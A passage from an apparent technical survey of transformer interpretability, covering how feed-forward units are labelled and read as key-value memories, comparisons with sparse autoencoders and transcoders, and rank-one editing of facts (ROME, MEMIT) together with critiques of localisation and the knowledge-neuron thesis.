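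One possible reason for such mismatches is that, in the two-layer form, a source's contribution depends on both its weight and the vector it supplies, so the weight alone doesn't determine it. Averaging may also explain some of the gap, since the weights were averaged over all layers, while nearly all of the embedding's effect was in the first third. Removing a source in early layers also leaves the model with few alternatives and an unfamiliar input, which could exaggerate the embedding's importance.

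*Directional Routing in Transformers* (Taylor, 2026) exposes part of the readout. It gives each head four learned directions and trains a small network, the router, to set how much of each direction to remove from the head's output. In a model with 433 million parameters, switching the router off cut accuracy at continuing repeated sequences from 93.4% to zero. Removing the three heads that seemed most responsible for this skill left accuracy at 92.5%.

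Taylor concludes that coordination between heads matters more than any single head. But the later layers had trained only on filtered outputs, so switching off the filter could disrupt them regardless of what the router had learned. On the prompt "The capital of France is", switching off the filter reduced the probability of "Paris" to almost zero, while setting every removal strength to one half preserved about 70% of the original probability. The model therefore needed some filtering for this fact, but mostly did not need the router's choices. On general text, however, fixed strengths worked very badly.

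The directions are partly readable. Taylor identified 25 that correspond to articles such as "the", and overriding their strengths changed the probability of an article by 6.2%. The override is better evidence than the label alone because it tests an effect the label predicts.

The design may also have a flaw. Taylor's formula gives the router the average of the whole sequence, including tokens that the model has yet to predict. If the implementation follows the formula, information about those tokens can leak into the predictions. A leak would fit the results, in which the benefit was largest for the first ten tokens and perplexity fell by 31–56% without any improvement in the average score on multiple-choice tests. Taylor instead attributes the smaller benefit at later positions to the detail lost in averaging a long text. Until someone rules out a leak, the model's dependence on the router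 is hard to interpret.

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) applied a sigmoid to each head's values, so that every entry lies between 0 and 1 and can represent whether a token has some property. Penalties during training encouraged entries to be rarely active, close to 0 or 1, or both. The output matrix $W_O$ stayed unconstrained. An earlier attempt to tie the head's output directly to vocabulary tokens had failed because the head learned to produce the same output for every text.

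Oskin counted a value entry as a selective detector if it varied across texts and was within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 for more than half of all tokens. In models with 125 million parameters, 38% to 62% of the entries met this criterion, depending on the design and the penalties. One selective entry responded to abstract nouns such as "mind" and "idea", and another to the ends of clauses. About half of the selective entries that Oskin sampled had a clear meaning.

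The criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because an entry that is almost always near zero can pass. In the model where every head had sigmoid values and both penalties, 59% of the entries passed, although only 0.1% of all values were above 0.9. That model predicted the last word of a passage correctly 23.1% of the time, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary model. Most of the other versions were closer to the ordinary model's accuracy, but Oskin trained each version only once.

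Oskin also combined a version of these heads with feed-forward units built from logical operations, and traced how the resulting model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The attention heads contributed little directly. One important feed-forward unit promoted superlatives by computing "A and not B", but both A and B responded to determiners such as "the". Knowing the operation, which is explicit in this architecture, doesn't explain why a difference between two determiner detectors should favour "worst".

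## What the units of feed-forward layers respond to and write

The hidden units of a feed-forward layer have fixed weights, so researchers can collect the texts that activate a unit and compare them with what the unit writes. This work grew out of a comparison between feed-forward layers and attention that dates back to the introduction of the transformer.

### From attention over parameters to key-value memories

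An early version of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", which starts from the similarity between the formulas for feed-forward layers and attention. If we call column $u$ of $W_1$ a key $k_u$ and row $u$ of $W_2$ a value $v_u$, a feed-forward layer's output is $\sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$, a sum of values weighted by how well the input matches their keys. The researchers replaced every feed-forward layer with attention over trained keys and values, using the same number of parameters. On English-to-German translation, two versions of this model scored 25.5 and 25.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary model, but they took 16 hours to train instead of 12.

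In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) merged the two kinds of layer by removing the feed-forward layers and giving each attention head $N$ extra key-value pairs. These pairs are learned in training and are the same for every text. In the two-layer form, such a head has $t + N$ hidden units at position $t$, one for each position so far and one for each extra pair. A single softmax covers them all, so more weight on the extra pairs leaves less for the positions in the text.

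On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, a merged model with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million. Removing the persistent vectors leaves a transformer with no feed-forward layers, which performed poorly. Giving the text and the persistent vectors separate softmaxes also made the merged model worse, so the competition between them for attention weight seems to help.

These results show that attention over fixed vectors can replace a feed-forward layer if a model trains with it from the start, but they don't show what the units in an ordinary feed-forward layer have learned.

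### What activates a unit

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Mor Geva and three co-authors, examines the units of an existing 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 ReLU units, for a total of 65,536.

The team picked ten units at random from each layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each of the 160 units, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated it most and described any pattern that at least three of them shared. The student also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

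The students found at least one pattern for every unit, with an average of 3.6 per unit, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. One unit in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic patterns in layers 10 to 16. A separate test on 1,600 units supported this division, since deleting the last token of a prefix changed a unit's activation more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers.

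The labels describe only a unit's strongest activations. On new text, 10% to 50% of a layer's units were active at any one position, so the average unit was active at the same share of positions. In a training text of 100 million tokens, that is at least ten million prefixes. The students read 25 of them, so a label can fit those 25 and miss most of what the unit does.

Even a unit's top prefixes don't always share a pattern. For one unit in layer 5, most end in "press", as a verb ("requires players to press") or a noun ("told the press"), but two end in "switched".

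Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, applied the same method to two 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on program code. Again, units in lower layers responded to syntax, such as keywords, and units in higher layers to more abstract constructs. To test the labels, they switched off the units whose top 50 prefixes involved a certain programming library, such as Python's numpy. The model became much less accurate on code that used the library, but its accuracy on other code barely changed. The labels therefore predicted which abilities the model would lose, at least for groups of units.

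### What a unit writes

To read a value, Geva's team multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, here called $U$, and applied softmax:

$$p_u = \text{softmax}(v_u U)$$

This gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A larger positive activation makes the distribution more concentrated but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

If a unit works as a memory of what follows a pattern, its value should favour the token that comes after the texts that activate it. In layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the token that actually followed the unit's top prefix. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%. Picking tokens at random from the vocabulary would give 0.0004%, but this is a weak comparison because some tokens are very common. The word "the" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so if every value ranked it first, agreement might be higher than 3.5%.

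Some individual units fit the memory account much better. Of the 100 values with the most concentrated distributions, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the value's top token followed at least one of the unit's top 50 prefixes. In the clearest example, from layer 15, "part" followed 92% of the prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

The team suggests that values in lower layers may be hard to read because those layers represent tokens differently from the output. Another possible reason is that multiplying a value by $U$ gives only the unit's direct contribution to the logits. Later heads and feed-forward layers read what an early unit wrote, and their responses may affect the prediction much more than the direct contribution does.

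Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that a value predict the next token and looked for groups of related tokens instead. If unit $u$ has activation $m_u$, adding $m_u v_u$ to the stream multiplies the probability of token $k$, before normalisation, by

$$\exp(m_u\, v_u \cdot U_k)$$

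where $U_k$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. If the exponent is 2 for "tea" and 0 for "car", for example, the unit makes "tea" about 7.4 times more likely relative to "car".

They sampled ten values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Graduate students then looked for concepts shared by at least four of each value's 30 top-ranked tokens. One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The table shows the share of top tokens that the students matched to a concept. The figures for single values and whole outputs leave out concepts that consist only of punctuation or very common words.

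| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single unit | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole feed-forward layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single values are clearly more readable than random vectors, and also more readable than the sums that the layer writes. This supports treating units as the parts to study. But nearly two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think their figures understate how many fit one, because people find it hard to spot patterns in lists of rare words and word fragments without context.

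The students found concepts in every layer, including layers where values almost never predicted the next token. The two results are compatible because a value can promote a group of related words without ranking the correct next token first.

Geva and colleagues also examined how tokens reach the top of the ranking, using the ten largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the token that the model finally predicted moved into first place, the largest increase in its score from a single contribution averaged 8.5, and the largest decrease averaged 4.9. When a token lost first place, these averages were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.6. Tokens therefore seem to lose first place mainly because the layer raises other tokens' scores above theirs. In the last few layers, however, some units strongly lower the leading token's score.

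To test causation, the researchers chose ten values in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of those units at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten values chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced toxic completions only to 52.7%, so human labels were a better guide to which values to choose.

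### How units combine

In the Wikipedia model, between about 400 and 2,000 units per layer were active at once, so each layer's output was a sum of many values, not the single entry that the word "memory" suggests. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* reports that in every layer, for at least about 68% of 4,000 test prefixes, the top token of the layer's output differed from the top token of every individual value.

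In the remaining cases, at least one value had the same top token as the layer. The token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Single units may therefore store some very common continuations, but most outputs depend on many units together.

The layer's output is then added to a residual stream that often already favours a particular token. For roughly a third of the prefixes, the model's final prediction was ranked first within the bottom few layers. Adding a feed-forward layer's output usually left the top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top token, and was usually one that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first.

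The team read 100 cases where the last feed-forward layer changed the prediction. In 66 of them the new word was unrelated to the old one (for example, "people" became "same"), and in the other 34 it was related ("later" became "earlier"). So even if every key and value has a good label, one can't predict a layer's effect from the label of its most active unit.

### Gated units

The Wikipedia model and GPT-2 have units with a single input vector. Most current models instead have gated units, such as SwiGLU or, in Google's Gemma 2 models, GeGLU, which uses GELU in place of Swish. A gated unit has a single value but no single key, because its activation is the product of a gate factor and a linear factor, each with its own input vector. The table gives the four combinations of signs of these factors for a SwiGLU unit.

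| Gate score | Linear score | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate score mostly determines whether the unit is active, and the linear score mostly determines the sign. When the activation is negative, the unit promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value's ranking. A complete description must therefore include the texts with the most positive and most negative activations, and both ends of the token ranking. The original method uses only one end of each.

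Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, found informative units of both kinds in four gated models. They appended each possible answer in turn to multiple-choice questions and recorded every unit's activation at the last token. Most units picked out the correct answer no better than chance. A few did much better, some because their activation was highest for the correct answer and others because it was lowest. For questions with eight choices, the probability of reaching 35.1% accuracy over 1,000 questions by guessing is about $6 \times 10^{-76}$, so luck can't explain the result even with hundreds of thousands of units to choose from.

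On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, the general level of the best feed-forward unit's activation depended on the question. Its activations for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily across questions, and only the comparison between answers to the same question was informative. These units therefore don't work like detectors with a fixed threshold.

The units' values were no easier to interpret. For the most accurate unit on each dataset, the ten tokens its value promoted most had no obvious connection to truth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the units may represent something more abstract than a group of words and that gating may make values harder to interpret. The correlation alone does not show that the model uses these units to choose an answer.

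### Raw units and learned features

A unit that responds to both "press" and "switched" may be a sign of superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units and each unit takes part in several. Many researchers therefore stopped labelling raw units and trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the output $y$ of a feed-forward layer and reconstructs it from a small number of active features. Leaving out the constant terms,

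$$y \approx \text{ReLU}(y\,W_{\text{enc}})\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

This is another two-layer network. Its hidden units are features, and there are usually more of them than the layer has units. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on all three kinds of hidden unit. For gated layers, they treated the product of the two factors as the activation. They also tested a version of the raw layer that sets all but the ten largest activations at each position to zero.

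The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 raw units. The autoencoder and the transcoder each have about 16,000 features. "Explanation" measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity on new text from its own description of when the feature is active. "Probing" measures how well a simple classifier can identify properties such as sentiment from a few features. "Splitting" measures how far a simple concept, such as words that start with S, is spread over several features, so lower is better. "Separation" measures whether one of two correlated properties, such as gender and profession, can be removed without the other.

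| Measure | Raw units | Ten largest only | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of output recovered | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Explanation | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Probing | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features offer only a limited advantage, and stress that raw units need no extra training and lose nothing in reconstruction. The absolute scores support this, but a layer with random weights (last column) scores almost as well on explanation and probing. Measured from that baseline, the raw units achieve only about 30% of the autoencoder's gain on explanation, and about 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. The reported uncertainty for the explanation scores is around ±0.25, which is larger than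 any of these differences, so the comparison can't settle how large the advantage is.

Keeping only the ten largest activations brings the explanation score close to the autoencoder's, but those ten units recover only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The most easily described part of the raw layer therefore accounts for little of what the layer writes.

One of the researchers also labelled 50 units or features of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each most strongly.

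| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten largest only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

"Nearly as interpretable" here means that 28% of raw units had a clear pattern, compared with 30% of autoencoder features. A larger share of transcoder features had one, mostly because more of them responded to particular words or punctuation marks. Geva's team had found a pattern for every unit, but they counted any pattern that appeared in at least three of 25 prefixes, and their model had no gates.

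The methods score similarly but often find different things. Ye and colleagues compared each raw value with the most similar output vector in the transcoder, and vice versa. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.9 as a match, and only 527 pairs reached it. For 41% of the raw units and 66% of the transcoder features, even the closest vector had a similarity below 0.3, which they counted as no match.

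They suggest that the transcoder may have broken up raw units into simpler parts, or that it may have invented features that the layer doesn't have. The similarity threshold can't separate these cases. If a raw value were the sum of twelve perpendicular features of equal length, its cosine similarity with each would be $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, so even a perfectly accurate decomposition would count as no match.

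Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use causal evidence to defend analysing models through their raw units. They looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the correct verb form, for example "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". To test a set, they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also replaced only the activations of the units in the set, which should remove the preference.

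With about 200 units, the result was nearly perfect on both tests, and raw units did as well as autoencoder features. The model has 458,752 feed-forward units, and the figure of 200 counts a unit separately at each position. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders because they compared them with the entries of the layer's output. Unlike the hidden units, those entries have no activation function to give them a special role. Using the hidden units made the required set about 100 times smaller than using the output entries.

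They also used a better method to estimate each unit's importance. A gated unit's activation is the product of two factors. Crediting each factor with the whole product would count the same effect twice, so an activation of 5.72 would receive a total credit of 11.44. The method therefore credits each factor with half the product.

Raw units avoid two faults of autoencoders that Arora and colleagues point out: an autoencoder leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, and it can split one concept across several features. But even when a small set of units causes a behaviour, those units may not have readable labels. Verb agreement is also a choice between only two forms, and more complex behaviour may need many more units.

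### Arithmetic in three formats

A unit with a stable role should keep that role when the same problem appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama 3 models the same simple calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Earlier research had found that such models use many units with partial rules, such as responding when an operand lies in a certain range or when the result has a certain remainder.

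In each format, they replaced the activations of single units at the last token with values from a different problem and ranked the units by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 units per layer. For addition and subtraction, the 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance when they left a few hundred shared units per layer unchanged from layer 16 upwards and replaced the activations of the other units in those layers with their averages. They left attention and the earlier layers intact.

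They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 units per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random units corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared set of units, not from the use of different units. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the copied activations came from layer 16 and above, and a simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream by layer 19. The copied activations may therefore have already contained the answer. If so, copying them would correct the output even if the failure had begun in an earlier layer or in an attention head.

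The same units take part in all three formats, but a unit's label from one format describes its role in another only approximately. The researchers assigned each shared unit to one or more families of rules, separately for each format. On average, only 30.6% of the units had exactly the same families in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and about 20% to 25% for the other operations. This measure is strict, because a unit with three families in one format and two of the same three in another counts as a mismatch. The average overlap between two formats, measured as shared families divided by all families in either, was 0.75.

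## Editing and building feed-forward memories

Editing tests the memory account of feed-forward layers more strictly than labeling units by the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. If a layer is a memory, a researcher should be able to rewrite one entry so that the model gives a chosen new answer to one question and keeps its old answers to the others.

### Finding a place to edit

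In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that matter when it completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, they recorded all activations. In the second, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored some activations from the first run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

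Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name, in ten neighbouring layers at once, raised it to as much as 15.0%. Restoring attention outputs at that token raised it by only 1.6 percentage points, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

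### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix $W_2$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. For a token with layer input $x$, the key is the vector of hidden activations $k = g(xW_1)$, and the value is the layer's output $v = kW_2$. An edit replaces $W_2$ with $W_2 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is chosen so that one key $k_*$ gives a new value $v_*$ while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

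Let the rows of $K$ be a sample of other keys, and let $r = v_* - k_*W_2$ be the change we want. The edit changes the other outputs by $K\Delta$, so the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert K\Delta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_*\Delta = r$$

With a row vector $\lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives $C\Delta = k_*^{\top}\lambda$, where $C = K^{\top}K$. If $C$ is invertible, then $\Delta = C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\lambda$, and the constraint determines $\lambda$. The result is

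$$\Delta = \frac{C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\, r}{k_* C^{-1} k_*^{\top}}$$

This update is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes every hidden unit's output row by a multiple of the same vector $r$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form to identify which layer someone has edited.

Editing studies use "key" to mean the pattern of activation across all the units, which varies with the text, whereas the labelling studies use it to mean a single unit's fixed column of $W_1$. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the editing definition to gated layers too, where the labelling definition fails.

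For a small example, take a layer with two hidden units, let $W_2$ be the identity matrix, and let the sample contain the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. We want the key $(0,1)$ to give $(2,1)$ instead of $(0,1)$, so $r = (2,0)$. Then

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_*^{\top} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

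The table compares this edit with a simpler one that adds $r$ to the row of the only active unit.

| Key | Output before | After the ROME edit | After changing only row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), edited | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

Both edits succeed, but the squared changes to the other two outputs add up to 2 with ROME and 4 with the simpler edit. ROME gets the smaller total by also changing the row of unit 1, which is inactive for the edited key. That would make little sense if each unit held a separate entry.

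In a real model, the editor has to find $k_*$ and $v_*$. Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ at the last token of the subject's name, averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the name. They use gradient descent to find $v_*$, aiming for a layer output that makes the model predict the new answer without changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". This search runs through all the later layers, so it can find a vector that produces "Paris" even if the model doesn't normally represent locations that way.

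The formula applies to any matrix, including a random one, so only the behaviour of an edited model can count as evidence about storage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses the formula on several linear maps in Mamba, a language model without attention heads or separate feed-forward layers.

### How far an edit spreads

The formula also predicts side effects within the layer. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

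$$k\Delta = \frac{k\, C^{-1} k_*^{\top}}{k_* C^{-1} k_*^{\top}}\; r$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key. In the example, it is ½ for $(1,1)$ and −½ for $(1,0)$. A good edit needs a fraction near 1 whenever the text is about the same subject and near 0 otherwise.

Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the old answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. The knowledge neuron method changes the output rows of a few selected units.

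| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits also affected freely generated text. After the edit above, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine.

CounterFact's paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject, so the key barely changes and the formula predicts that the edit will work on them. The formula also predicts that the layer will add the same $r$ for every question about the same subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, the words that indicate a location come after the subject, so the causal mask keeps them out of the key. *Precise Localization of Memories* reports this problem in methods like ROME, which often respond only to the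 subject and therefore disturb other facts about it.

### Localisation against editing

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they compared the strength of the tracing effect with the success of the edit, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

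The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 changed many facts that seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because it probably reflects mostly ROME's failures at layer 28, the last layer tested. Average success was above 96% at every other tested layer, so there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit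 had to restore the right answer when the input was noisy, the task most similar to tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can override the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues' tracing results also fit this distinction. Restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time, yet rewriting a single layer changed the answer almost every time.

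Tracing did help by pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But researchers can now edit without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements at the default layer of an editing toolkit.

### The knowledge neuron dispute

The knowledge neuron thesis, which Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes a stronger claim about location. It holds that two to five feed-forward units can express a fact, and that suppressing them makes the model less likely to state it. Niu, Liu and colleagues used the same method to look for units that express grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), since right and wrong answers are easier to define there.

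A search of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, found one unit for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural unit to zero made plural determiners significantly less likely, including ones that weren't part of the search, such as "several". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often goes with plural nouns but doesn't require one. The unit therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

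Suppressing these units rarely changed the model's choice. Across the four kinds of sentence tested, the largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%. Results for facts were also weak. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME's edits succeeded in over 96% of cases, but Niu and colleagues found that success was much lower when they reversed the edited relation or replaced a word with a synonym. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that changed who treats a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

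These failures are evidence against calling the contents knowledge, but weaker evidence against calling them a key-value memory. "Tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache", so the spreading formula predicts that the edit will carry over only to the extent that the two keys overlap. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's associations run in one direction and that the reverse statement needs its own edit. The test with Rome is also hard to pass, because the model still has the true fact about Italy and the edit has to outweigh it.

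Later work has not settled how localised the storage of a fact is. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that some facts have no stable set of units and that the units a search finds often depend on the question's wording. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* supports localisation, but reports that 1% of units contribute significantly to a specific fact. In a model with as many units as Llama 3 8B, that would be about 4,600 units, far more than the original two to five.

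Niu and colleagues reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change behaviour. They argue that current edits are poor because they change only feed-forward weights and ignore the rest of the circuit, including attention. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), still lists storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as rival hypotheses, alongside work that traces facts through both. It also cites a 2024 comparison in which changing keys (the first-layer weights) generally worked better than changing values, the only part that ROME changes.

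### Many edits and their consequences

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts many together, accepting a small error on each new fact to reduce damage to old ones. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, allows only changes that leave the outputs for a chosen set of old keys unchanged. If the layer in the example had a third unit, inactive for both sample keys and active for the edited one, adding $r$ to that unit's row would make the edit without changing the output for either sample key.

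Liang and colleagues show why this protection becomes harder to maintain when edits cover several domains, such as facts, safety and sentiment. Suppose a layer has 100 hidden units, and the keys to protect span 70 dimensions in one domain and 60 in another. Protecting either domain alone leaves 30 or 40 dimensions free for an edit. If the two sets of keys together span 95 dimensions, protecting both leaves only 5. Liang and colleagues found that existing methods, including AlphaEdit, often lose earlier edits as they move from one domain to the next.

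Their method orders the domains to reduce conflicts between neighbours and, where conflict remains high, stops protecting the less important directions in the old keys. The method improved results across five domains and three models, but it frees space by giving up some protection, so it can't remove the limit.

Edited models also have trouble reasoning from the new fact. In an example that Niu and colleagues take from earlier work, an edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard. After the edit, the model should say that Humphrey studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with 90% of simple paraphrases. One possible reason is that the model must retrieve "Harvard" before it can look up Harvard's location. If the edited layer comes after the layers that normally supply the location, those layers have already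 run by the time the model retrieves "Harvard".

### Layers built to store facts

Another approach is to build a layer whose contents are known from the start. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, do this without gradient descent. They give each hidden unit two random input vectors and use the product of the two scores as its activation. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations and the facts are pairs $(x_i, v_i)$ of an input and a value, the second matrix is

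$$W_2 = \sum_i \phi(x_i)^{\top} v_i$$

A linear-attention head builds its matrix from the context in the same way, using tokens instead of facts. For a new input $z$, the layer returns the sum of the values $v_i$, each weighted by $\phi(z)\cdot\phi(x_i)$, which is on average proportional to $(z \cdot x_i)^2$. Squaring reduces interference. For vectors of equal length, a stored input with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to $z$ gets about 1% of the weight of an exact match.

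The layer stores a fact if its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. For inputs and values that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that storing $F$ facts takes a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. No design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can scale better when there are as many possible values as facts. With 10,000 of each, for example, every fact needs at least $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits.

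A unit in Llama 3 8B has 12,288 trained numbers, far more than are needed to store the roughly 17 bits that pick out one token from a vocabulary of 128,000. This is a reason to doubt that a model would use one unit per fact. Garcia and colleagues point to evidence that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, which would require many facts to share units.

In a transformer, attention gives a fact-storing layer a noisy version of its input, so producing the correct output for the exact input is not enough. Garcia and colleagues placed a trained fact-storing layer after a frozen attention layer and tested whether the model could recall a fact about one token among irrelevant ones. The model became accurate only once the correct value scored clearly higher than the closest alternative.

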